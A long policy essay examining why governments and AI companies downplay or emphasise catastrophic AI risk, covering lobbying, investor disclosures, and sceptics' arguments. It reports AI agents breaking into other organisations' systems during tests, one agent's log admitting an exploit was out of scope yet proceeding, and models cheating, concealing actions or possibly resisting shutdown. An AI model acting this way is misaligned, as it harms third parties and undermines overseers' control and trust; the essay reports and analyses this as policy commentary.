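The same anonymous lawmaker told Solender that Congress needs "a better handle" on AI and favoured a select committee, a special panel on the subject. The lawmaker reasoned that it would be "a waste" to have their own staff learn about AI in depth when such a panel could "do that work for me".

AI affects the work of many committees, so any one that studies it closely must supply all the staff time itself but shares the benefit with the rest. A select committee would solve this, but some members privately object that it might intrude on the jurisdiction of existing committees. Most of Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support and a decent chance of succeeding, so the turf dispute may only delay it. But even a delay leaves no one in charge while committees wait for one another, and one of Nathan and Hyams' interviewees thought that turf battles defeat even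 well-designed systems.

Low expectations may add to the delay. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), 24 US experts rated 11 kinds of measure over three rounds in early 2025. They thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years, and they grew more doubtful over the three rounds that most of the options were feasible. Mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards ranked among the least promising. Romanosky and colleagues suggest that decision-makers concentrate on steps that need no federal involvement, such as schemes that reward people for finding and disclosing risks. This is practical, but if every adviser follows it, Congress will rarely see a serious proposal for anything larger. The experts gave their answers before the events of 2026, so their forecast may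 be out of date.

### Have officials heard the argument at all?

The explanations so far apply to officials who know about the danger, but CeSIA's head thinks most don't. He estimates that more than half of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk, and he considers this the main reason they aren't worried.

He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he met at international forums didn't know that serious people see a big problem. He bases this largely on two years of his own meetings rather than a survey. The policymakers he met are not a random sample, and his organisation exists to hold such conversations, so it would gain if funders believed him, as he acknowledges.

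He also reports that about 40 members of the US Congress, or 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence by mid-2026. Others may have discussed these subjects privately, and the number was doubling roughly every five and a half months, so the figure will have dated quickly. He also counts how many of the 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI used certain words. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one.

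That search missed people who expressed the same worry in other words. A reader who used an AI model to check the submissions found that 108 of them, again 7%, raised loss of control or something like it. CeSIA's head replied that loss of control is not the same as extinction. He had rechecked 64 submissions that his team's tool had flagged for AI pursuing its own goals, and found only about nine (0.6% of all 1,534) that described extinction or a comparable disaster. These counts cover what organisations wrote to the UN, which is weak evidence of what ministers have heard.

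The policy analyst Dean Ball explains the silence differently. After an AI summit in Delhi, he reported that officials had heard of artificial general intelligence and chosen to dismiss it, partly because many regard it as an American imperialist idea. CeSIA's head accepts that some policymakers have discussed the risk and were not persuaded. To support his own view, he can point to Canada, where a single campaigner from the group ControlAI got members of parliament from several parties to sign a statement about the risk, and hearings followed. But legislators give up very little by holding hearings, so this doesn't show how they would respond to a measure that required sacrifices.

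Better information could matter a great deal to some officials. In the invented example, an official who raised their estimate of the annual risk from 1% to 3% after a good briefing would switch from waiting to acting. The briefing would not change the political harm from taking the precaution, the size of the penalty or China. Nathan and Hyams compare this to climate change, where senior decision-makers have long accepted the science but still do not act decisively.

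## Why do some companies play the risk down and others play it up?

Much of what officials hear about AI comes from the companies that sell it, and those companies contradict one another. Nvidia's chief executive has accused Anthropic's chief executive of exaggerating the danger. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and less than a month later sold them $81 billion of shares. Self-interest could explain either position, so it is hard to tell what the executives believe.

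### Reasons to keep quiet

A company that warns about its own product gives customers a reason to buy elsewhere, and if it slows down to make the product safer, a rival may overtake it. Investors may also object. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* describes how analysts could judge Anthropic too slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first, even if Anthropic had been right to wait. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against its stated public purpose.

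Anthropic's founders have some protection from this pressure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, says they jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Other shareholders can't outvote them on those matters but can still sell their shares. Anthropic also has $750 billion in computing commitments, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, and must pay some of that regardless of customer demand.

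Companies also have a legal reason to say little about the risk. Someone who sues for negligence usually has to show that the company could have foreseen the harm, and an essay by the chief executive predicting that harm would help them show it.

Warnings can also annoy politicians. In October 2026 the Republican senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying he did not understand how the company could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno wanted Amodei to talk up national security instead.

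### Reasons to speak

Warnings can help a company recruit. Amodei has written that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. He says he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may give that reason whether or not it is true.

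Danger is also a kind of advertisement, since a system that could end civilisation sounds as if it could manage a company's accounts.

A company may want rules that are harder for its rivals to afford. Suppose audits and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's revenue at about $35 billion in the year to September 2026. The rules would cost Anthropic about 0.06% of that revenue, but would cost a start-up with sales of $50 million 40% of its revenue. Political scientists call it regulatory capture when companies shape rules to serve themselves instead of the public.

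But a careful company can have a better reason to want rules. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation. So a company that spends heavily on safety can lose business because of an incident at a rival that doesn't, and it gains if the law makes the rival spend on safety too.

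Some executives who warn of catastrophe may mean what they say. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI model to sell at the time. People who shared this view went on to start or join several of the leading companies, and some of them probably still hold it.

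### Manufactured doubt

Companies in other industries have responded to evidence of danger by telling the public that the science was uncertain. In December 1953 the heads of several US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) describes how they chose to call for more research instead of attacking the findings directly. Historians call this method manufactured doubt. A company can use it without proving that its product is safe, by funding studies that make the evidence less clear-cut, promoting scientists who disagree, and saying that it is too early for the government to act.

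The oil company ExxonMobil is one of the best-documented cases, because researchers can compare what its scientists predicted with what its executives told the public. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes checked the temperature projections the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 against the warming that followed. Depending on the test, 63–83% of the projections were accurate. On average, the projections showed 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as those by academics and governments. Yet in 1999 the chief executive said that climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models". ExxonMobil has rejected the conclusion that its public statements contradicted what it knew.

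In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum asked whether the same could happen with AI. He thought most doubts about superintelligence at the time were honest, but he expected large companies to develop a strong profit motive to encourage those doubts to avoid regulation. He expected the tactic to work because the subject is inherently uncertain and companies could easily find real sceptics to quote.

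The companies now have that motive, but several of the largest have talked about catastrophe themselves, which is the opposite of what Baum feared. No one has produced an internal document in which an AI company predicts a catastrophe that it denies in public. Even with such a document, a comparison like the one Supran and colleagues made would be difficult. They checked ExxonMobil's projections against recorded temperatures, and there is no similar way to check an estimated 10% chance of extinction.

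Technology companies still use the older method when they are accused of harm that has already happened. Kayser-Bril notes that in a March 2026 trial over addictive design, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products. A company could cast doubt on the harm it does today while taking superintelligence seriously.

### How companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how companies influence US rules. The table shows how many experts mentioned each of the most common channels.

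| Channel | What companies do | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influence which problems policymakers consider at all | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby and argue for particular policies | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence research, for example by funding it | 10 |
| Information management | Control what outsiders learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefit from officials' respect for prestigious people | 7 |
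| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |

These counts show how often each channel came to mind, not how powerful it is. Companies can use most of the channels either to raise alarm or to calm it. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals too heavily over others, which could include focusing on extinction at the expense of discrimination or fraud. Although some AI lobbyists say their product might kill everyone, most of the policies that AI companies have lobbied for are similar to those sought by the oil and drug industries.

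### Silence by contract

Companies can control what outsiders learn more easily if former employees can't talk. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, by Kelsey Piper in Vox in May 2024, reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than their savings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

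Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the clause and had never taken back anyone's shares. Piper then published company documents that included the clause and his signature. Within a week of her first report, OpenAI told former employees it would not enforce the agreements.

The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns, and not to punish people who go public when other routes fail. They explained that whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

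The agreements gave OpenAI strong financial leverage over what its former staff could say while its chief executive was warning the world about extinction. They don't show that OpenAI designed them to hide catastrophic risk. Companies in many industries use such clauses to prevent embarrassment of any kind, though few threaten shares that people already own. Whatever OpenAI intended, the silence of former employees before May 2024 was poor evidence of the company's safety.

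### What five companies have said over time

In June 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called fears that AI would threaten humanity "preposterously ridiculous". Two years later Mark Zuckerberg, who was spending billions on building superintelligence, wrote that it would raise "novel safety concerns". LeCun has since left Meta and kept his doubts about today's language models, so he was evidently not just repeating the company's line. (His new company is betting on a different kind of AI, so he still has something to sell.)

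Nvidia supplies chips to most of the leading developers and would lose sales in a slowdown. In June 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and claimed Amodei thought AI was "so scary that only they should do it". Anthropic replied that Amodei had never said that.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, which suffer most from rules with a fixed cost. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI is code under human control and does not want to kill anyone. He divided people who call for regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who expect to profit from the rules, and counted AI executives among the bootleggers. The names come from Prohibition, when both groups wanted to end legal alcohol sales.

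These positions match the companies' interests, but the companies may still hold them sincerely, because someone who thinks AI is harmless is more likely to invest in it.

OpenAI's record is harder to defend. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency to license the most capable models. A month later Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the "high-risk" category of its AI law. In 2025 OpenAI asked the US government to override state AI laws, and Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". His warnings may have been sincere throughout, but for those two years they did not predict what his company would ask for.

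In 2024 AI companies took sides over SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and made them liable for some catastrophes. Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes that would weaken it, including removing the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of these changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but he didn't formally endorse it. The governor vetoed it. In June 2025 Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules and asked for a federal standard that would make developers disclose how they test their models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. That September Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder Californian law that mostly requires disclosure.

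### The essays of autumn 2026

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He gave two reasons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had recently attacked systems outside their assigned task. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access.

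Altman agreed and promised to let evaluators in too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the idea but said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If so, "pacing" at his company would not reduce the danger from models that escape control before release.

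Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. He asked Congress to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier developers. The six-week delay applied to the start of training, although The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* at one point described it as a delayed release.

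Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that there should be "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one whose goals match theirs, if it were far beyond their understanding. This is a bigger claim than Amodei's, because it means better training would not solve the problem. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes the limits they want as flexible, and limits mean little until someone defines them and says who will enforce them.

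Meta's change of tone was the most abrupt. In November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, posted that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of it. He also rejected the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. Common Dreams quotes the statistician Will Fithian, who agreed with most of the post but noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should intervene. Wang wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path", but that wish doesn't commit any particular company to do anything.

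Fithian's complaint applies less to Amodei. His proposals were more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Critics still thought the proposals too weak. Amodei continued to call a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

### What Anthropic told its investors

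Some people expected Anthropic's stock market listing to reveal what the company really believed. The State of AI, a small website, argued that talk of extinction had done the company almost no harm for five years and had set it apart from competitors. Statements in a prospectus carry more legal risk, because investors can sue if information is false or missing.

Anthropic repeated the warning in its IPO prospectus. It devoted 93 of the 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and told investors that models might resist shutdown and that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. It also admitted that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that Anthropic says it may become less able to measure whether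 its models are aligned as they get better at hiding their aims.

The length of the risk section proves little. Investors may sue a company for leaving out a risk that later materialises, but seldom for listing too many, so lawyers list every risk they can. Mills counts 69,800 words on risk in Anthropic's filing and 15,600 in Meta's, but the filing of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, has 50,400. Comparing the wording of Anthropic's filing with what its people said elsewhere is more informative.

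| Subject | In the prospectus | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | It "could" happen | Amodei: 10–25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science: over 10% within the decade that AI kills everyone |
| Ability to prevent it | No assurance that Anthropic's efforts will succeed | Hubinger: no plan yet to align superintelligence |
| AI that improves AI | Needed to keep up with rivals, in Mowshowitz's reading | Amodei: Congress should impose a waiting period |
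| Delay in training | A delay that could hurt the business | Amodei: a higher standard of safety |

(Amodei's figure is looser than it looks. Nolan treats it as the chance that AI destroys humanity, while the version Moreno quoted was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".)

Moreno thought Anthropic was too alarmist to be selling shares. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thought it played the danger down "quite a lot" and made Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. The contrast in the table supports him, at least on tone. An investor who read only the prospectus would learn that extinction was possible, but not that the person in charge of preventing it put the chance above 10% within a decade. The prospectus also uses the phrase "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026),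 but gives no assurance that the company will achieve that purpose.

### Does alarm serve the companies?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that hurt start-ups. Kayser-Bril, in his article for the European group AlgorithmWatch, makes nearly the opposite accusation. He argues that executives talk about extinction to distract politicians from discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms, and so avoid regulation. Both accusations could be true of different companies, but it would be strange if the same warnings led to both more regulation and less.

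The two accusations and sincere belief lead to different expectations about what companies will do.

| If warnings are mainly… | Lobbying | Delays | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distraction or advertisement | Against costly rules, often in private | Cheap and well publicised | Support in general, opposition to actual bills |
| A way to burden rivals | For rules with high fixed costs | No reason to delay its own models | Support, especially if small companies are not exempt |
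| Sincere | The same in private as in public | Costly, even without publicity | Support for limits on itself |

OpenAI's lobbying from 2022 to 2025 fits the first row well. Kayser-Bril's other evidence is weaker. He points out that none of the executives who signed the March 2023 letter calling for a moratorium observed one, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic never signed it. He also says that the European Commission's president adopted the language of extinction in September 2023 and pushed to weaken the EU's AI law a few months later. The Commission's main proposal to weaken the law came in November 2025. In between, the EU finished the law and added extra duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The Zurich experiments described earlier also found no sign that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harm.

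Sacks's charge fits some of what Anthropic does. In an opinion piece for The Blaze, Wilcox (2026) argues that the company benefits from suspicion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying Anthropic. Amodei also supports an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. The ban would cost Nvidia the most and hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so his support is little evidence of whether he would accept a limit that hurt Anthropic.

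But SB 53 would be a poor choice for a company that wanted to crush start-ups. Its heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Amodei pointed out in reply to Sacks. At the invented cost of $20 million used earlier, any company above that line would pay less than 4% of its revenue. In his November essay, Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter rules in many areas, and careless companies to stay liable for damage even if they had followed the AI rules, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want a single lenient law and protection from lawsuits. The proposed waiting period would also bind whichever company had the best model, which Mowshowitz thought was Anthropic that autumn.

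The delays are harder to interpret. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to start training. The company had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus, as a risk to the business, before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. It also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models ten days before the listing, though it kept some newer models from general release until it had better filters against misuse. Although Anthropic is calling for a slower pace, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about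 twice as fast as a year earlier.

Investors did not seem to mind the six-week delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the second essay, but they were recovering from a fall, and index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise is poor evidence that warning about AI risk is profitable.

According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had delayed its Mythos model for longer, from February to June, and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. These decisions are stronger evidence of concern about the risk than a postponed training run, because the companies held back products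 they could have sold. But a company that feared only lawsuits might have done the same, particularly OpenAI, whose agents had already broken into another company.

Anthropic has also narrowed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped the pledge for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change could reflect a sincere fear of losing the race to a careless rival, or a fear of losing customers.

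Advertising alone doesn't explain Anthropic's behaviour well, since an advertiser wouldn't need to ask for lawsuits and stricter state laws. Belief and interest together explain it better. They are hard to separate because, if Anthropic's executives are right, most of the rules it supports would reduce the danger while letting it stay among the leading companies. Outside evaluators may make some of its claims easier to check. Six METR researchers have had access similar to employees' since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Amodei has said that he will extend the training delay if security and alignment aren't good enough by January. If an extension let a rival overtake Anthropic, it would be much harder to dismiss as marketing.

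## Which arguments are used to set the warnings aside, and how good are they?

An argument against the warnings can be good or bad whether or not the person making it has a financial stake in AI. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists about 35 such arguments and sorts them into six groups.

| Group | What the objector claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | The problem can wait, or others matter more | Superintelligence is too far off |
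| Technical | The danger can't arise, or people can easily stop it | We can always turn it off |
| AI safety | Safety work is impossible, or can't start yet | Nobody can do it before the systems exist |
| Ethical | The outcome would be acceptable, or the gamble is worth it | Let the smarter beings win |
| Biased | Reasons that Yampolskiy puts down to bias | Most AI researchers aren't worried |
| Miscellaneous | Something else will take care of it | Regulation will prevent problems |

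Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, takes a side in this debate, as he thinks nobody can guarantee lasting control of a superintelligent system. His survey discounts the views of everyone except AI safety researchers, most of whom chose the field because they were already worried. A longer survey with the same main title, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), distinguishes sceptics, who accept some danger but doubt its extent, from denialists, who dismiss it. It classifies objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that they are mistaken. Both surveys are more useful for finding arguments than for judging them.

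In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to identify where the two sides' reasoning differs, without deciding who is right. They used three language models to extract the reasoning of guests on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show that often features AI researchers. The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, including 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic ones. The researchers then used the models to compare optimistic and pessimistic conclusions by different speakers and find the conflicting premises.

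About 40% of the underlying disagreements were about cause and effect, and 26% were about forecasts. Only 19% were about present facts and 11% about values. Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and language models classified the disagreements. But if the result is roughly right, evidence could settle much of the argument, at least for people who haven't yet taken a side.

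### "There is no evidence for it"

In 2009 a panel of AI experts reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. In 2023 the Washington Post called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk", according to *Big bang, low bar*. Ten of the podcast's optimists said there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Others argued that AI would have no drive to harm anyone, because people design it and it did not evolve.

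Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, objects more generally that every doomsday story depends on a long series of ifs, and that the doom never arrives if any one of them fails. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) similarly questions the classic argument for extinction step by step, asking whether there will be an intelligence explosion, whether it will produce superintelligence and whether that would be lethal.

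The objection is valid but limited. If each of those three steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all three is 12.5%. If each has a 20% chance, it is 0.8%. Doubting every step therefore greatly lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe, but 0.8% is still a lot for something that could kill everyone. The chain also leaves out misuse, since a terrorist could use an engineered virus without an intelligence explosion.

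Sceptics now also have to explain the incidents of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems during tests. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, discussed the best-known case, the attack on Hugging Face, with Yascha Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* (2026). OpenAI had switched off the models' safety controls for the test, he pointed out, and the thousand agents were one program running many times in parallel. He blamed the company for a badly designed test and called extinction by AI a "made-up risk", about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow. (No company is trying to bring the aliens here.)

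The Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu makes a stronger version of the argument. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), he accepts that models cheat and conceal what they do, but he blames companies for training them to score well on narrow measures, such as completed tasks or users' approval. He sees no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better.

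This argument holds only if companies take the necessary precautions, and they may not. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who see AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, discuss the attack in their newsletter essay *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026). They think known methods of controlling AI agents would have prevented it. But OpenAI hadn't used those methods, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions".

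Acemoglu's explanation also supports the warnings more than he seems to intend. Most accounts of how people could lose control of AI begin with a model that learns to pursue a measure its makers didn't quite intend. In one log he quotes, an agent noted that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", but went ahead because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing it.

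Some critics object mainly to the language. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) complains that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and hides more important issues. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. That may well be right, but the company whose systems they broke into suffers the same harm either way. The Breakthrough article itself says that software need not be autonomous to do terrible damage.

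So it has become hard to maintain that AI systems won't get round the restrictions people place on them. But the incidents don't show that a more capable system would do lasting harm, or that people would fail to stop it. The agents were apparently trying to do well on a test, and nothing suggests that they had plans beyond it. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that everyone found out about the behaviour while it was far from causing serious harm, and that the agents were bad at hiding what they had done. They take this as support for their view that dangers will appear gradually and visibly, but many safety researchers expect agents to get better at hiding what they are doing. Later incidents should show which prediction is better.

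LeCun answers that people will develop countermeasures, as they have against spam. A personal AI assistant would filter out another AI's attempts at manipulation before they reached its user. Yampolskiy replies that there is no second chance after an extinction. The attacks of 2026 were all small enough to recover from, so they can't show which of the two is right.

Someone can reject loss of control and still accept that AI poses other catastrophic risks. Kaplan himself counts biological warfare among the real existential risks, and AI could make it easier. Yampolskiy thinks deliberate misuse is the hardest case for sceptics to answer, because no technical argument can rule out someone building a dangerous system on purpose.

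### "It distracts from present harms"

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors wanted serious discussion of "actual risks" and action to contain them. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in *Scientific American*. Their complaint has some force, because people are already losing money to deepfake fraud and biased systems can deprive them of jobs.

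*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the three Zurich experiments described earlier, which tested this claim. Hoes and Gilardi ran them online in 2024 and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, so the total was 10,800 people.

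The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. The first group's were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, the second's about harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

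In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The researchers worried that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how big its impact would be. The third experiment included all three questions. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings.

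| What people rated | Scale | First result | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Only the two changes in the top row and the +0.18 below them remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses at once. The headlines therefore made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more capable of causing immediate harm.

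The fall of 0.42 is the only result that supports the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. In the third experiment, the change was small and in the opposite direction. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect in that experiment between about −0.2 and +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42. People in every group also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

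Hoes doesn't seem to have wanted to defend talk of extinction, a motive that might have biased her towards this result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes her announcement of the paper, in which she called the existential threat "sci-fi doom".

Still, the experiments tested only one version of the argument. In the University of Zurich announcement, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A critic could accept all the results in the table and reply that the two concerns compete for ministers' time, research grants and places on a summit agenda, all of which are limited. That version is more plausible but much harder to test, because testing it would require knowing what governments would have done if nobody had talked about extinction. The EU covered both present harms and the most powerful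 models in the same law, so acting on one concern does not always exclude acting on the other.

Some measures address both current harms and catastrophic risks. Narayanan and Kapoor propose making companies liable for what their agents do, which would give the companies a reason to prevent today's break-ins as well as much worse ones. Even if warnings of catastrophe did distract people from current harms, that would only show that people should divide their attention differently, and it would not make catastrophe any less likely.

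### "We have heard this before"

Breakthrough Journal's writers have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from predictions of apocalypse. They say that new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones, and that the remedies are less sweeping than either those predicting catastrophe or their critics suggest. This is a reasonable starting point, since most people who have predicted the end of the world have been wrong, but the lesson to draw from a false alarm depends on why the predicted disaster didn't happen.

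The millennium bug is the most commonly cited example of an exaggerated warning, but it is hard to interpret. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have read the year 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January. The bug was real and did cause some harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them got wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. But Italy and Russia spent far less on repairs than the US or Britain and also had little trouble, which suggests that some of the money was wasted. However, those two countries may have relied less on computers, or benefited from software that suppliers had fixed for everyone. Nobody knows what would have happened without the repairs, so the case doesn't show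 whether alarms of this kind are usually exaggerated.

The swine flu scare of 1976 is a clearer false alarm. That winter, a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. Experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. By the time vaccinations began in October, the strain had disappeared without spreading widely, so vaccination doesn't explain why there was no pandemic. About 45 million people were vaccinated, and there was roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 of them.

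OpenAI raised a false alarm in February 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use it for deception and abuse. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. This gives people some reason to be sceptical when a company says its newest model is too dangerous to release.

Acting on warnings can be sensible even if most of them turn out to be false alarms. If a government takes precautions against every disaster with a 1% chance of happening, the precautions will prove unnecessary about 99 times in 100, but the policy may still be worth it if the remaining disaster is bad enough. The harm that precautions can do also has to be counted, as the swine flu case shows.

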